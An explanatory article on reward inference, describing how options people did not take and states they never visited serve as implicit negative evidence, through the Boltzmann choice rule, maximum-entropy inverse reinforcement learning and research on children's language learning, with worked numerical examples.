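# Unchosen options and unvisited states as evidence about what people want

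## What can an option that nobody took say about what people want?

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, usually so that a machine can act on the estimate. Most of the evidence is what people did, and the rest is options they had but didn't take. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives an example of how a machine might use those untaken options. A robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. It has no instructions about carpets and has never seen anyone make the trip, but the carpet is pristine. People have been moving about nearby for some time, so if they didn't mind walking on the carpet, it would probably be dirty by now. Most likely they avoided it on purpose, and the robot can reasonably conclude that it should take the path too.

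A clean carpet suggests that people avoided it only if they could have crossed it and would have left footprints. The idea of inferring preferences from a scene comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which uses an example where the carpets don't show footprints. Alice has been walking around a room that contains a fragile vase and some carpets. The vase is intact, which suggests that she took care with it, since many ways of crossing the room would have broken it. But the carpets look the same whether or not she stepped on them, so a robot observing the room learns almost nothing about her preferences regarding them. The intact vase and a clean carpet that would have shown footprints are both implicit negative evidence, which is information that an option is less wanted, inferred from its absence rather than from a statement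 or correction.

### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

A reward function gives each state of the world or course of action a number meant to capture how much a person wants it. Researchers often build it as a weighted sum of features. For the carpet world, Jeon and colleagues use three features (avoiding the rug, not getting dirty, and reaching the goal), and the learner has to find the weights. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete walk from the door to the goal. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces and the learner observes.

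Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrated behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a busy motorway, which could learn from recordings of earlier merges how drivers weigh speed against safety. Copying the drivers is simpler, but they explain that a copied policy (a rule for what to do in each state) can become useless after a slight change in the surroundings, while the preferences behind it usually still apply.

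Some behaviour is too hard to demonstrate. A person can't easily steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but can recognise a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore used preference comparisons. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The researchers left pairs of the last kind out of the data.

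Developers of language models now collect the same kind of judgement about text, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two completions, which are texts that a model produces in answer to a prompt, and the one the rater judges worse is called the rejected completion. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred completion recommends a polite apology with an explanation, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

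### Choice sets and grounding functions

Jeon and colleagues propose a single way to interpret evidence as different as a clean carpet, a demonstration and a judgement about two clips. They treat each as the result of a person choosing from a set of options, where the choice was roughly the best one by the person's own reward function. They call this reward-rational implicit choice, with "implicit" referring to the fact that in many cases nobody laid the options out.

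Applying the formalism requires a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains the options the person was choosing among. For a comparison, it is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, the learner usually takes it to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. The grounding function, written ψ, maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. It is needed because the reward function scores trajectories, but people often choose something else, such as a sentence or a button.

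When a person switches off a robot halfway through a task, they could instead have done nothing, so the choice set has two options. Pressing the switch grounds to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The press is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, and the robot can infer that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still. If the robot's model omitted the option of doing nothing, pressing the switch would be the only choice under any reward function, and the press would carry no information.

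An instruction that nobody gave can also be evidence about what people want. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey perfectly by never moving again. But if the person had wanted it to stay still, they could have said so more directly, and the fact that they didn't is evidence that they wanted something else. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and in the formalism it follows from including the other possible instructions in the choice set.

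Later researchers have used the recipe for more kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, covers six, including numerical ratings and corrections to a trajectory.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

The formalism still needs a link between options and rewards. People do not always pick the best option available, and a learner that assumed they did would have no way to account for a slip. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). For a choice c from a choice set C it reads:

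P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

Here r is a candidate reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If an option grounds to several possible trajectories, their expected reward replaces r(ψ(c)). The denominator is the normaliser, also called the partition function.

The unchosen options enter the calculation only through the normaliser, which makes the probabilities of all the options add up to one. One option can therefore become more likely only if another becomes less likely. Suppose a person can reach the goal by a path, across a carpet, or by a tedious detour through the garden, and let β be 1. If the path and the carpet both have reward 1 and the garden has reward 0, the probability of taking the path is e/(e + e + 1), about 42%. If the person instead dislikes walking on the carpet,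 so that this route has reward −1, the probability of the path rises to about 67%, although its own reward is unchanged. Seeing the person take the path is therefore some evidence that they dislike walking on the carpet.

The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that function gives the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. If "dislikes the carpet" and "doesn't mind it" began as equally likely, a single walk along the path raises the probability of dislike from 50% to about 61%. If a locked door stood between the person and the carpet, crossing the carpet would not be an available option and would drop out of the sum over options. Both hypotheses would then give the path the same 73% probability, so the walk would provide no evidence about whether the person dislikes the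 carpet.

Only differences in reward matter here, because adding the same amount to every option's reward multiplies the numerator and the normaliser by the same factor, which cancels. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero because the comparisons could not fix an absolute level. So the fact that nobody took an option can lower its estimated reward only relative to the options that people took.

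How much weight the unchosen options carry depends on β. At β = 0, the person picks uniformly at random under every reward function, so the learner can infer nothing from the choice. A negative β describes somebody who tends to pick the worse options.

The Boltzmann rule can be derived from different assumptions about how people choose. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person satisfices, settling for options that on average fall short of the best by some fixed amount. Many probability distributions fit that description. Choosing the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further assumption about the person, gives the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. Zeng and colleagues describe another derivation, from the study of discrete choice, in which the person perceives the reward of each option with some random error and takes whichever seems best. If the errors are independent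 and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the formula is the same.

Neither derivation shows that real people choose this way, and Christiano and colleagues had to modify the rule to use it. They expected human raters to make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the question, whereas the rule implies that mistakes almost disappear when one clip is much better than the other. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The rule is still the usual choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions, though it proposes adjusting β, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the rule to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch together.

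### A person who never errs

As β grows without limit, the rule describes a perfectly rational person, who only ever picks an option with the highest reward. The probabilities drop out and the choice turns into a list of inequalities:

r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c in C

where c* is the option the person chose. In words, the chosen option is at least as good as each other one. There is one inequality for each unchosen option, although many of them may be redundant.

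What a learner can infer from unchosen options depends on how they differed from the choice. In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one that doesn't cross the rug. This rules out every reward function on which crossing the rug is good, but it leaves the value of the goal open, because both routes got there. A demonstration of the same route rules out more. Some of the other trajectories never reach the goal, so the goal can't be bad, and some graze the rug, so getting it dirty can't be good.

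The advantage of demonstrations can be temporary, as a simulation in the same work shows. The learner had to recover reward functions in 25-by-25 grid worlds, and it could request demonstrations, comparisons, or whichever it expected to rule out the most candidates. Averaged over 50 true reward functions, demonstrations ruled out many candidates at the start and then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more, and a mixture combined the fast start with the better final result. The learner treated every answer as a hard inequality, which assumes that people choose without error, so real answers would presumably teach it less.

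The "at least as good" inequalities also have a weakness, because a reward function that gives zero to everything satisfies all of them. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. The Boltzmann rule with a finite β reduces the problem. Under this rule, the all-zero function gives each of n options a probability of 1/n, while a function that ranks the observed choice above the others gives that choice a probability greater than 1/n. The observation therefore favours the second function, though it doesn't exclude the all-zero one.

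### Listed and unlisted alternatives

The same formula applies to a demonstration, a comparison of two completions and the present state of the world, but the unchosen options are very different in each case.

| Evidence | What the person chose | What the person did not choose | Did anyone list the alternatives? | What the options ground to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The trajectory that the learner observed | All other trajectories the person could have produced | No | Themselves |
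| Comparison | The preferred completion | One rejected completion | Yes, the rater saw both | Themselves |
| State of the world | The state that the learner finds | Other states that could have arisen by now | No, and the history is unseen too | The histories that could have led to each state |

The set of options for a demonstration can be defined in more than one way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats a demonstration as a series of small choices, one at each step, so the normaliser runs over the actions available at that step instead of over whole trajectories. Each action's score includes the reward the person can expect afterwards, so a turn towards the carpet still counts as a first step onto it.

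When the options are completions, the choice set is known with certainty and has only two members. The normaliser therefore has two terms, and it leaves out every unlisted completion, meaning any other text the model could have produced for the prompt.

The state of the world fits the formalism least well because it results from many smaller choices rather than a single choice among states. Shah and colleagues simulate the past and add up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories and treat the observed state as an option chosen over the other states that might have come about. They acknowledge that the two calculations are not equivalent.

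In two of the three rows, the learner has to guess what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues write that an implicit choice set is useful because a person can choose among far more trajectories than anyone could list and show, but "also risky" because nobody observes it. A learner that gets it wrong may infer a worse reward function. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that in bad cases the robot comes to believe the opposite of the truth. The same problem arises with language models. Zeng and colleagues write that learning from demonstrated answers is limited because the model assumes complete information on the "menu of available choices". For a written answer, that menu would be everything the writer might have written instead.

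## How much should an absence count?

When a person passes up an option, the learner has to decide how far to lower its estimate of how much they want it. Let p be the probability that the person takes the option if they want it, and q the probability that they take it if they don't. After seeing them pass it up once, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that they want it by

(1 − p) / (1 − q)

Since q can't be less than zero, this factor can't be smaller than 1 − p. If a person who wanted the option would take it 95% of the time, passing it up can cut the odds that they want it to a twentieth. If they would take it only 10% of the time, passing it up can cut those odds by at most a tenth, even if people who don't want the option never take it. So an absence is strong evidence only if the person would probably have taken the option had they wanted it.

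### Ten walks past a carpet

Suppose a person walks to the same place every day and can either follow a path or cross a carpet. The learner assigns equal probability to three possibilities: crossing the carpet is worth 1 point more than the path, the same as the path, or 1 point less. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the chance of crossing on any one walk as 0.731, 0.5 or 0.269, respectively.

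The person then takes the path ten times in a row. The learner calculates the probability of this under each hypothesis by raising the chance of a single trip to the tenth power. The result is about 0.000002 if the person likes the carpet, 0.001 if they are indifferent and 0.044 if they dislike it. Only the ratios between these numbers matter, so the learner rescales them to add up to one, which gives the third column of the table.

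| Reward of the carpet relative to the path | Chance of crossing it on one walk | Probability after ten walks along the path | Probability after the same ten walks, if there was a 70% chance that the person never knew of the carpet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.00004 | 0.331 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.331 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.978 | 0.337 |

One walk would have raised the probability of dislike only from 33% to 49%. The rest of the certainty comes from repetition, and a little algebra shows what else contributes to it. Let g be the number of points at stake, so that the carpet is worth g more than the path to someone who likes it and g less to someone who dislikes it. The chance of taking the path is 1/(1 + exp(βg)) for the first person and exp(βg)/(1 + exp(βg)) for the second. Dividing one by the other leaves exp(−βg), so n walks along the path multiply the odds of liking against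 disliking by

exp(−n × β × g)

In the example this is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A single walk would be equally strong evidence if 10 points were at stake, because someone who liked the carpet would give up a lot by avoiding it. If the person chose much less reliably, with β = 0.1, evidence this strong would take a hundred walks at 1 point each.

Telling dislike from indifference is harder. An indifferent person takes the path half the time whatever their β, so each walk along it at most halves the odds that they are indifferent. Ruling out indifference therefore takes repeated observations, even with a person who never makes a mistake.

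### If the person never knew about the carpet route

The last column of the table adds a 70% chance that the person never knew they could cross the carpet. Someone who didn't know would take the path every time, regardless of how they felt about carpets. The probability of ten walks along the path is then 0.7 plus 0.3 times the earlier figure, which comes to 0.7000, 0.7003 and 0.7131 for the three hypotheses. These are so close that the ten walks barely change the learner's beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

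More walks don't fix this. The 0.7 is the same under every hypothesis and stays constant, while the part that distinguishes the hypotheses shrinks towards zero as walks accumulate. The probability of dislike peaks at 36.5% after the second walk and then falls back towards one third. The learner does find out that the person probably didn't know about the route, since most people who knew would have tried it by now. After ten walks, the probability that they didn't know has risen from 70% to over 99%.

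A different kind of information could help. If the learner found out that the person had known about the carpet route all along, the ten walks would again count in full, and the probability of dislike would rise to 0.978.

Observing more walks stops helping because one fact, whether the person knows about the carpet, explains all ten. Suppose instead that the person knows about the carpet, but somebody locks the door to it on a random 70% of days, and the learner can't tell which. Each walk then has an independent 30% chance of having been a real choice. Ten walks along the path raise the probability that the person dislikes the carpet to about 61%, and further walks keep raising it. Researchers who study consumer choice call the options a person has in mind that person's consideration set, and a learner can be wrong about it in other ways too.

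A learner that leaves out the possibility of ignorance makes what logicians call the closed-world assumption. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* explains that a reasoner using this assumption treats a statement as false if it can't find a proof, because it assumes it would have found any proof that existed. Likewise, the learner assumes the person would have crossed the carpet by now if they had wanted to.

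People also rely on beliefs like this, which can be wrong. In two preregistered experiments, Schipper and Mazor asked participants whether a letter had appeared in moving visual noise and how confident they were. Participants were better at detecting smaller letters but believed that larger ones were easier to see. When they reported no letter, their confidence followed this belief rather than how visible the letters were. A reward learner that wrongly assumes the person knew about the carpet will make a similar error, assigning 98% probability to a dislike for which it has almost no evidence.

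### Second-best options

Even if the person knew all their options, an absence shows only that they wanted an option less than the one they took, and they may still have wanted it a good deal. Suppose someone eats at the same café every day and values the soup at 10 points and the salad at 9. If their β is 5, they will order the salad less than 1% of the time, and there is a 93% chance that they won't order it at all in ten lunches. If they hated the salad, they would almost certainly not order it either. Ten lunches without salad are therefore almost no evidence of whether the salad is a close second choice or one they hate. A learner that took the absence for dislike might throw the salad away on a day when the soup had run out.

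A person with a high β rarely takes anything but the option they like best. This makes their favorite easier to identify but hides how they rank the other options.

If a person is less reliable, the learner can overestimate how much they dislike something. The 0.978 in the carpet example depends on −1 being the lowest reward the learner considered. If it had also considered −10, with the same prior probability as the others, −10 would have ended up at about 96% and −1 at about 4%. This is because someone who disliked the carpet by 1 point would on average cross it between two and three times in ten walks, whereas someone who disliked it by 10 points would almost never cross it. An absence alone always favours the lowest reward on the learner's list, and only the prior can counteract this.

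The absence does give an upper limit on how much the person wants the option. *Missing data as data* describes the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb: if something doesn't happen in n observations, the interval from 0 to 3/n is a 95% confidence interval for how often it happens. After a hundred walks without a crossing, the person probably crosses less than 3% of the time. With β = 1, this puts the carpet at least 3.5 points below the path. After a thousand walks the limit is 0.3%, or 5.8 points below, so ten times as many observations lower the limit by only 2.3 points. The absence gives no lower limit, because the person could want the carpet even less and still always take the path.

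### Sentences that children never hear

The term "implicit negative evidence" comes from research on how children learn language. English speakers can say both "I opened the door" and "The door opened". They can also say "The rabbit disappeared", but not "I disappeared the rabbit". Children eventually learn this, though *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) explains that parents rarely tell children a sentence is ungrammatical, and that children ignore these corrections when they get them. Such corrections are explicit negative evidence. Implicit negative evidence is the absence of a sentence from everything the child hears.

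Many linguists call this "indirect negative evidence". Clark and Lappin (2009) quote a 1981 passage in which Noam Chomsky allowed that a learner might rule out structures that don't turn up where "they would expect to be found". The absence matters only if the learner had reason to expect the structure, and p expresses this condition in the formula for the odds.

Linguists disagree about whether children learn this way. One side relies on Gold's 1967 theorem that nobody can learn a language with infinite recursion, as most human languages have, from grammatical sentences alone. A learner could adopt a grammar that allows too much and never hear a sentence that contradicts it. On this view, children must be born with some knowledge of what languages can be like. Clark and Lappin reply that Gold made the task unrealistically hard by requiring the learner to succeed however the sentences are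 presented. A learner that can assume nothing about how its examples were selected can't conclude anything from what is missing.

Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, tried to show how much a child could learn from an absence. In their example, "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one," the word "one" means "red ball" and not just "ball". Every red ball is also a ball, so a child who thought "one" meant "ball" would never hear the sentence used in a way that proved them wrong. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003) had argued that children must therefore know the answer innately. Regier and Gahl pointed out that if "one" meant only "ball", the second ball should sometimes be blue. The absence of such cases is evidence against the broader meaning.

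Their calculation uses the size principle, under which each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over everything it allows. A hypothesis that allows many kinds of observation gives each a low probability, so a narrower hypothesis that also fits the data becomes more likely relative to it with each example. If all the animals we hear barking are dogs, this supports "only dogs bark" over "all animals bark", although both are consistent with what we heard. The Boltzmann rule gives the same result when a person finds some set of options equally good and would never take any other. The normaliser is then proportional to the number of options in the set, and each has a probability of one over that number.

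Regier and Gahl's model starts with four equally likely hypotheses about what "one" refers to. Only one of them predicts that the ball must be red. Balls come in two colours, so each time "one" refers to a red ball, the other three hypotheses lose half their weight relative to the correct one. After five such sentences, the correct hypothesis has a probability of about 91%. Adults produced 31 sentences of the right form in 164 hours of recorded conversation with two children. At that rate, a child would hear five in about 27 hours of conversation, or a few days.

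Regier and Gahl admit that their model has a perfect memory and that it leaves out sentences in which "one" means just "ball". They also chose its four hypotheses, and later simulations suggest that such choices matter a lot. Pearl and Lidz (2008) found that a general-purpose learner failed on the same problem when it updated on all the data, but succeeded when a language-specific filter restricted which data it used. A Bayesian model in *Indirect Evidence and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2009) did learn the meaning of "one" from realistic input without the innate constraint that linguists had thought necessary. However, it started with other knowledge of language, and whether a child could acquire that knowledge without innate constraints remained an open question. A learner can learn a lot from an absence if it already has a good idea of what the possibilities are.

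### Does it matter where the examples came from?

A sentence can be missing from a set of examples because it is ungrammatical, or because whoever picked the examples happened not to include it. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether adults take this difference into account. They taught 22 people an invented language with three-word sentences about cartoon animals. One of its four verbs appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order, which was correct for some of the other verbs. Hsu and Griffiths wanted to know whether participants would accept the verb in the second order.

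All participants saw the same 96 sentences and learned which ones were grammatical. Half believed that the grammatical sentences came from an adult who always spoke correctly and the ungrammatical ones from a child who always made mistakes, so they had reason to think that the adult's sentences reflected how people use the language. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then got feedback, so they had no reason to think that a speaker would have used the missing combination if it were allowed.

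The participants who learned from the adult overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of those who learned from feedback accepted it. Two computer models had differed in the same way when Hsu and Griffiths trained them on the language. A model that estimated how often speakers use each word order with each verb rejected the combination. A classifier that only learned to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical accepted it, because most of its examples with that verb and most of its examples with that word order were grammatical.

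Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference between the groups in a second experiment, with 50 adults and more verbs that allowed two orders, and in a third, with 80 adults and a rule about contractions. These results call for some caution. In the first experiment, the participants who learned from the adult were stricter overall. They accepted a verb that they had heard nine times in each of two orders only about 70% of the time, compared with 100% in the feedback group. The first experiment also included ungrammatical sentences, and when Hsu and Griffiths removed them in a further experiment, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. They also didn't test children.

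In the first experiment, the participants also described scenes in the new language. The feedback group used the missing combination in only 20% of their sentences with that verb, although most of them had judged it grammatical. So they had learned which word order was usual for the verb without concluding that the other one was wrong. A reward learner similarly has to distinguish options that people rarely take from options they don't want.

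### Rare options

Yang (2015) uses data on the English that adults speak to children to argue that, in practice, children can't learn from absences. In one disputed case, a child hears "the cat that is asleep" but never "the asleep cat", and could conclude that the shorter phrase is wrong. The blog post *indirect negative evidence* (2016) quotes Yang's explanation of why this inference fails. Under Zipf's law, a few words and phrases make up most of what people say, and the great majority are very rare. Any one child will therefore never hear many grammatical phrases, and can't easily tell them from ungrammatical ones.

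Suppose "the asleep cat" would appear in one in 10,000 sentences about cats if it were grammatical. Even then, a child who had heard a thousand sentences about cats would have about a 90% chance of never having heard it, so its absence could reduce the odds that it is grammatical by only about 10%. In Regier and Gahl's model, by contrast, the wrong hypotheses predict a ball that isn't red half the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the missing sentences should have turned up. Yang thinks children use sentences they do hear. They could notice that "asleep" occurs in the same places as words like "here" and "out", and treat it the same way.

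The same problem arises for a learner that watches someone walk through a room. There may be a thousand equally good routes, and after ten walks at least 990 of them will be unused. The person had a 99% chance of missing any particular route even if they had nothing against it, so its absence is almost no evidence that they dislike it. But if 500 of the routes cross a carpet and the person doesn't mind carpets, the chance that all ten walks avoid it is only 1 in 1,024. The learner can therefore infer much more from the absence of a group of routes than from the absence of any one of them, provided it can recognise what the routes have in common.

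## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning lower the reward of places nobody went?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses features to identify what unused routes have in common. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose routes through a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Any group of drivers will leave most possible routes untried, so the researchers described each route by 22 numbers, such as its miles of interstate and its count of hard left turns, and learned a weight for each. Their method raises the weight of a feature that drivers used more than the current weights predict, and lowers the weight of one they used less.

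### From average features to probabilities

Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory τ, meaning the amount of each feature it contains, and let θ be the list of weights. The reward of the trajectory is the weighted sum θ·f(τ). Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can earn as much reward as the demonstrator, without knowing the weights, by matching the demonstrator's average feature counts. If taxi drivers average four miles of interstate and two left turns per trip, the learner should too.

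Many different probability distributions over routes have the same averages, though, and some of them strongly favour one route over another with identical features. Nothing in the data supports such a preference. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the averages. To find it, they maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to the averages matching and the probabilities adding up to one. Each feature's constraint gets a multiplier θₖ, and the constraint on the total gets a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each trajectory to zero gives

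−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

and solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′

This is the Boltzmann choice rule again, with Z as the normaliser. β is missing because doubling it and halving every weight would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the learner can set it to 1. The reward weights are the multipliers. A weight of zero means the average for that feature needed no adjustment, and a large negative weight means the demonstrations contain far less of the feature than they otherwise would.

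### Observed counts minus expected counts

The learner still has to find the weights. It looks for those that make the demonstrations most probable. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

where f̃ stands for the average feature counts that the learner observed. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of f(τ) under the current model. So the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

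∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f]

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. The observed counts come only from what people did. The expected counts include every trajectory in the choice set, weighted by the probability that the current model gives it, so all of the negative evidence enters through them.

The effect on unvisited places is easiest to see if each place has its own feature, which counts the visits to it. For a place that nobody visited, the observed count is zero and the gradient is minus the expected number of visits. Suppose a garden has ten routes from the door to the gate. All of them start in the hall, then five follow a paved path, four cross the lawn and one goes around the pond. There is also a locked shed that no route can reach. The person has only ever taken the paved path. If every weight starts at zero, the model treats the ten routes as equally likely, and the first gradient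 looks like this:

| Place | Observed visits per trip | Expected visits per trip | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paved path | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pond | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Locked shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody visited the lawn, the pond or the shed, but the gradient is different for each. The lawn's weight falls four times as fast as the pond's because the model predicted four times as many visits to the lawn. The shed's weight doesn't change. Neither does the hall's, since the person had to walk through the hall whether or not they liked it. As the weights of the lawn and the pond fall, the model predicts fewer visits to them, so each further step lowers their weights by less.

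### Computing the expected visits

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impossible in a large network. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected visits in two passes. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and calculates the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from each place. Comparing these sums gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts where trips begin and follows these probabilities, adding up how often a trip would reach each place.

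"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" restricted the taxi drivers' choice set to a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", which made learning faster. The restriction also limited the negative evidence, because a route outside the class has no term in the normaliser, and the fact that no driver took it can't lower any weight. Other ways of avoiding the full sum, such as sampling, also have side effects.

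The data came from 25 drivers over twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the learner's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival learning method. These gains are useful but modest, and they measure how well the weights predict ordinary trips. They don't test whether the learned penalty was right for a kind of road that drivers hardly ever used.

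How often the learner expects a place to be visited also depends on whether the model compares whole routes or single turns. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The rival model assigns probabilities one junction at a time, valuing each turn by the best route beyond it, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. If the separate route crosses some grass and nobody takes it, the rival model starts with a larger gap between expected and observed crossings. It would therefore lower the weight of grass faster, only because the other two routes share their first stretch.

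### Three routes and a patch of grass

Now suppose there are just three routes, equal except that one crosses grass, and let θ be the weight of grass. The two paved routes have reward 0 and the third has reward θ, so the probability of crossing the grass is

exp(θ) / (2 + exp(θ))

A person makes N trips and never crosses it. Each trip took one of the paved routes, which have probability 1/(2 + exp(θ)) each, so the total log-likelihood is −N log(2 + exp(θ)). Its gradient is

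−N × exp(θ) / (2 + exp(θ))

This is minus the expected number of crossings in N trips under the model. It is −N/3 at θ = 0 and about −0.003N at θ = −5. Because it is negative for every θ, lowering the weight always improves the fit slightly. The best-fitting θ is therefore minus infinity, whether N is 1 or a million.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) states that the maximum-entropy approach leads to a unique solution for the reward parameters. In the grass example, the limiting distribution over routes is unique: the person never crosses the grass and takes each paved route half the time. But no finite weight produces that distribution. A finite solution requires the observed average number of crossings per trip to lie strictly between the lowest and highest averages that any mixture of routes could give, and zero is the lowest. If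 the person had crossed the grass once in 20 trips, the best-fitting model would give the grass a probability of 1/20, which corresponds to a finite weight of log(2/19), or about −2.25.

### The prior sets the size of the penalty

In practice, the learner needs a prior to stop the weight from falling forever. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes large weights of either sign less plausible. With a standard deviation of 1, it subtracts θ²/2 from the log-likelihood, and the most probable weight satisfies

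θ = −N × exp(θ) / (2 + exp(θ))

The prior pulls the weight up towards zero, the absence of crossings pulls it down, and the weight settles where the two balance. The table gives that weight for two priors, one three times as wide as the other.

| Trips without a crossing | Weight of grass, prior with standard deviation 1 | Probability of crossing under that weight | Weight of grass, prior with standard deviation 3 | Probability of crossing under that weight |
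|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.87 | 17% | −2.25 | 5.0% |
| 20 | −1.69 | 8.4% | −3.29 | 1.8% |
| 100 | −2.84 | 2.8% | −4.58 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | −4.67 | 0.5% | −6.53 | 0.07% |

After 20 trips, tripling the width of the prior lowers the weight more than 80 more trips would. The data determine the sign of the penalty, but for a feature that no demonstration touches, the prior determines its size, however many trips there are.

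The width of the prior can change what a robot does. Suppose someone digs up both paved routes, and the robot has to choose between crossing the grass and taking a detour with a penalty of 3 points. After 20 observed trips, the penalty for grass is 1.69 points under the narrow prior, so the robot crosses it, and 3.29 points under the wide prior, so the robot takes the detour. The observed trips are the same in both cases, and the person who made them never chose between grass and a long detour.

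In the garden with ten routes, 20 trips and the narrow prior give the lawn a weight of −1.07 and the pond −0.48, while the shed stays at zero. The person avoided the lawn and the pond with equal consistency. The pond's penalty is smaller only because the model predicted few visits there from the start, so a robot would be wrong to conclude that the person prefers the pond to the lawn.

Other priors can leave the weight at zero despite an absence, until the learner has seen enough trips. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the learner only has a sample of trips, so it shouldn't have to match the observed averages exactly. Allowing some slack is equivalent to a prior that penalizes each unit of weight by a fixed amount, whether the weight is positive or negative. If this penalty is 2 in the grass example, five trips leave the weight at zero, because they pull it down with a force of at most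 5/3. The pull can exceed 2 only from the seventh trip on, when the weight starts to fall, and 20 trips bring it to −1.50.

A learner can't avoid the issue by choosing a flat prior either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that if every reward function within a certain range is equally likely, more of that range can fit one course of behaviour than another. Suppose one path leads to a bench, and a second path forks towards two more. If the learner has the same flat prior for each bench's reward, it gives a two-in-three chance that the best bench lies beyond the fork, so it would expect people to go that way before it had seen anyone move.

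### Penalties for places that nobody considered

A weight learned in one garden applies wherever the same feature occurs. If the robot has learned that grass lowers the reward by 1.69 points, it will apply the same penalty to a football pitch the person has never seen. Nobody declined to walk on the pitch, because it was never one of the options. It gets the penalty only because the learner describes both places with the same grass feature.

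It is often useful for a learned reward to extend to places nobody visited. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rusu, Praturu and colleagues studied visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They divided the floor into 30-centimetre cells and described each cell by its distance from 13 exhibits and its position in the room. They trained the learner on the walks of just 18 visitors. Their reward function uses 15 learned numbers rather than a separate one for each cell, so it gives every cell a reward, including any that none of the 18 stepped on.

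The penalty can also end up on the wrong feature. Suppose the grassy route is also muddy, and grass and mud have separate weights. The only route with either feature has both, so the demonstrations constrain only the sum of the two weights. After 20 trips without a crossing, the standard normal prior splits the penalty evenly, at −1.08 each. The robot will then avoid muddy paths without grass, although the person may not mind mud. One trip along such a path would start to separate the two weights.

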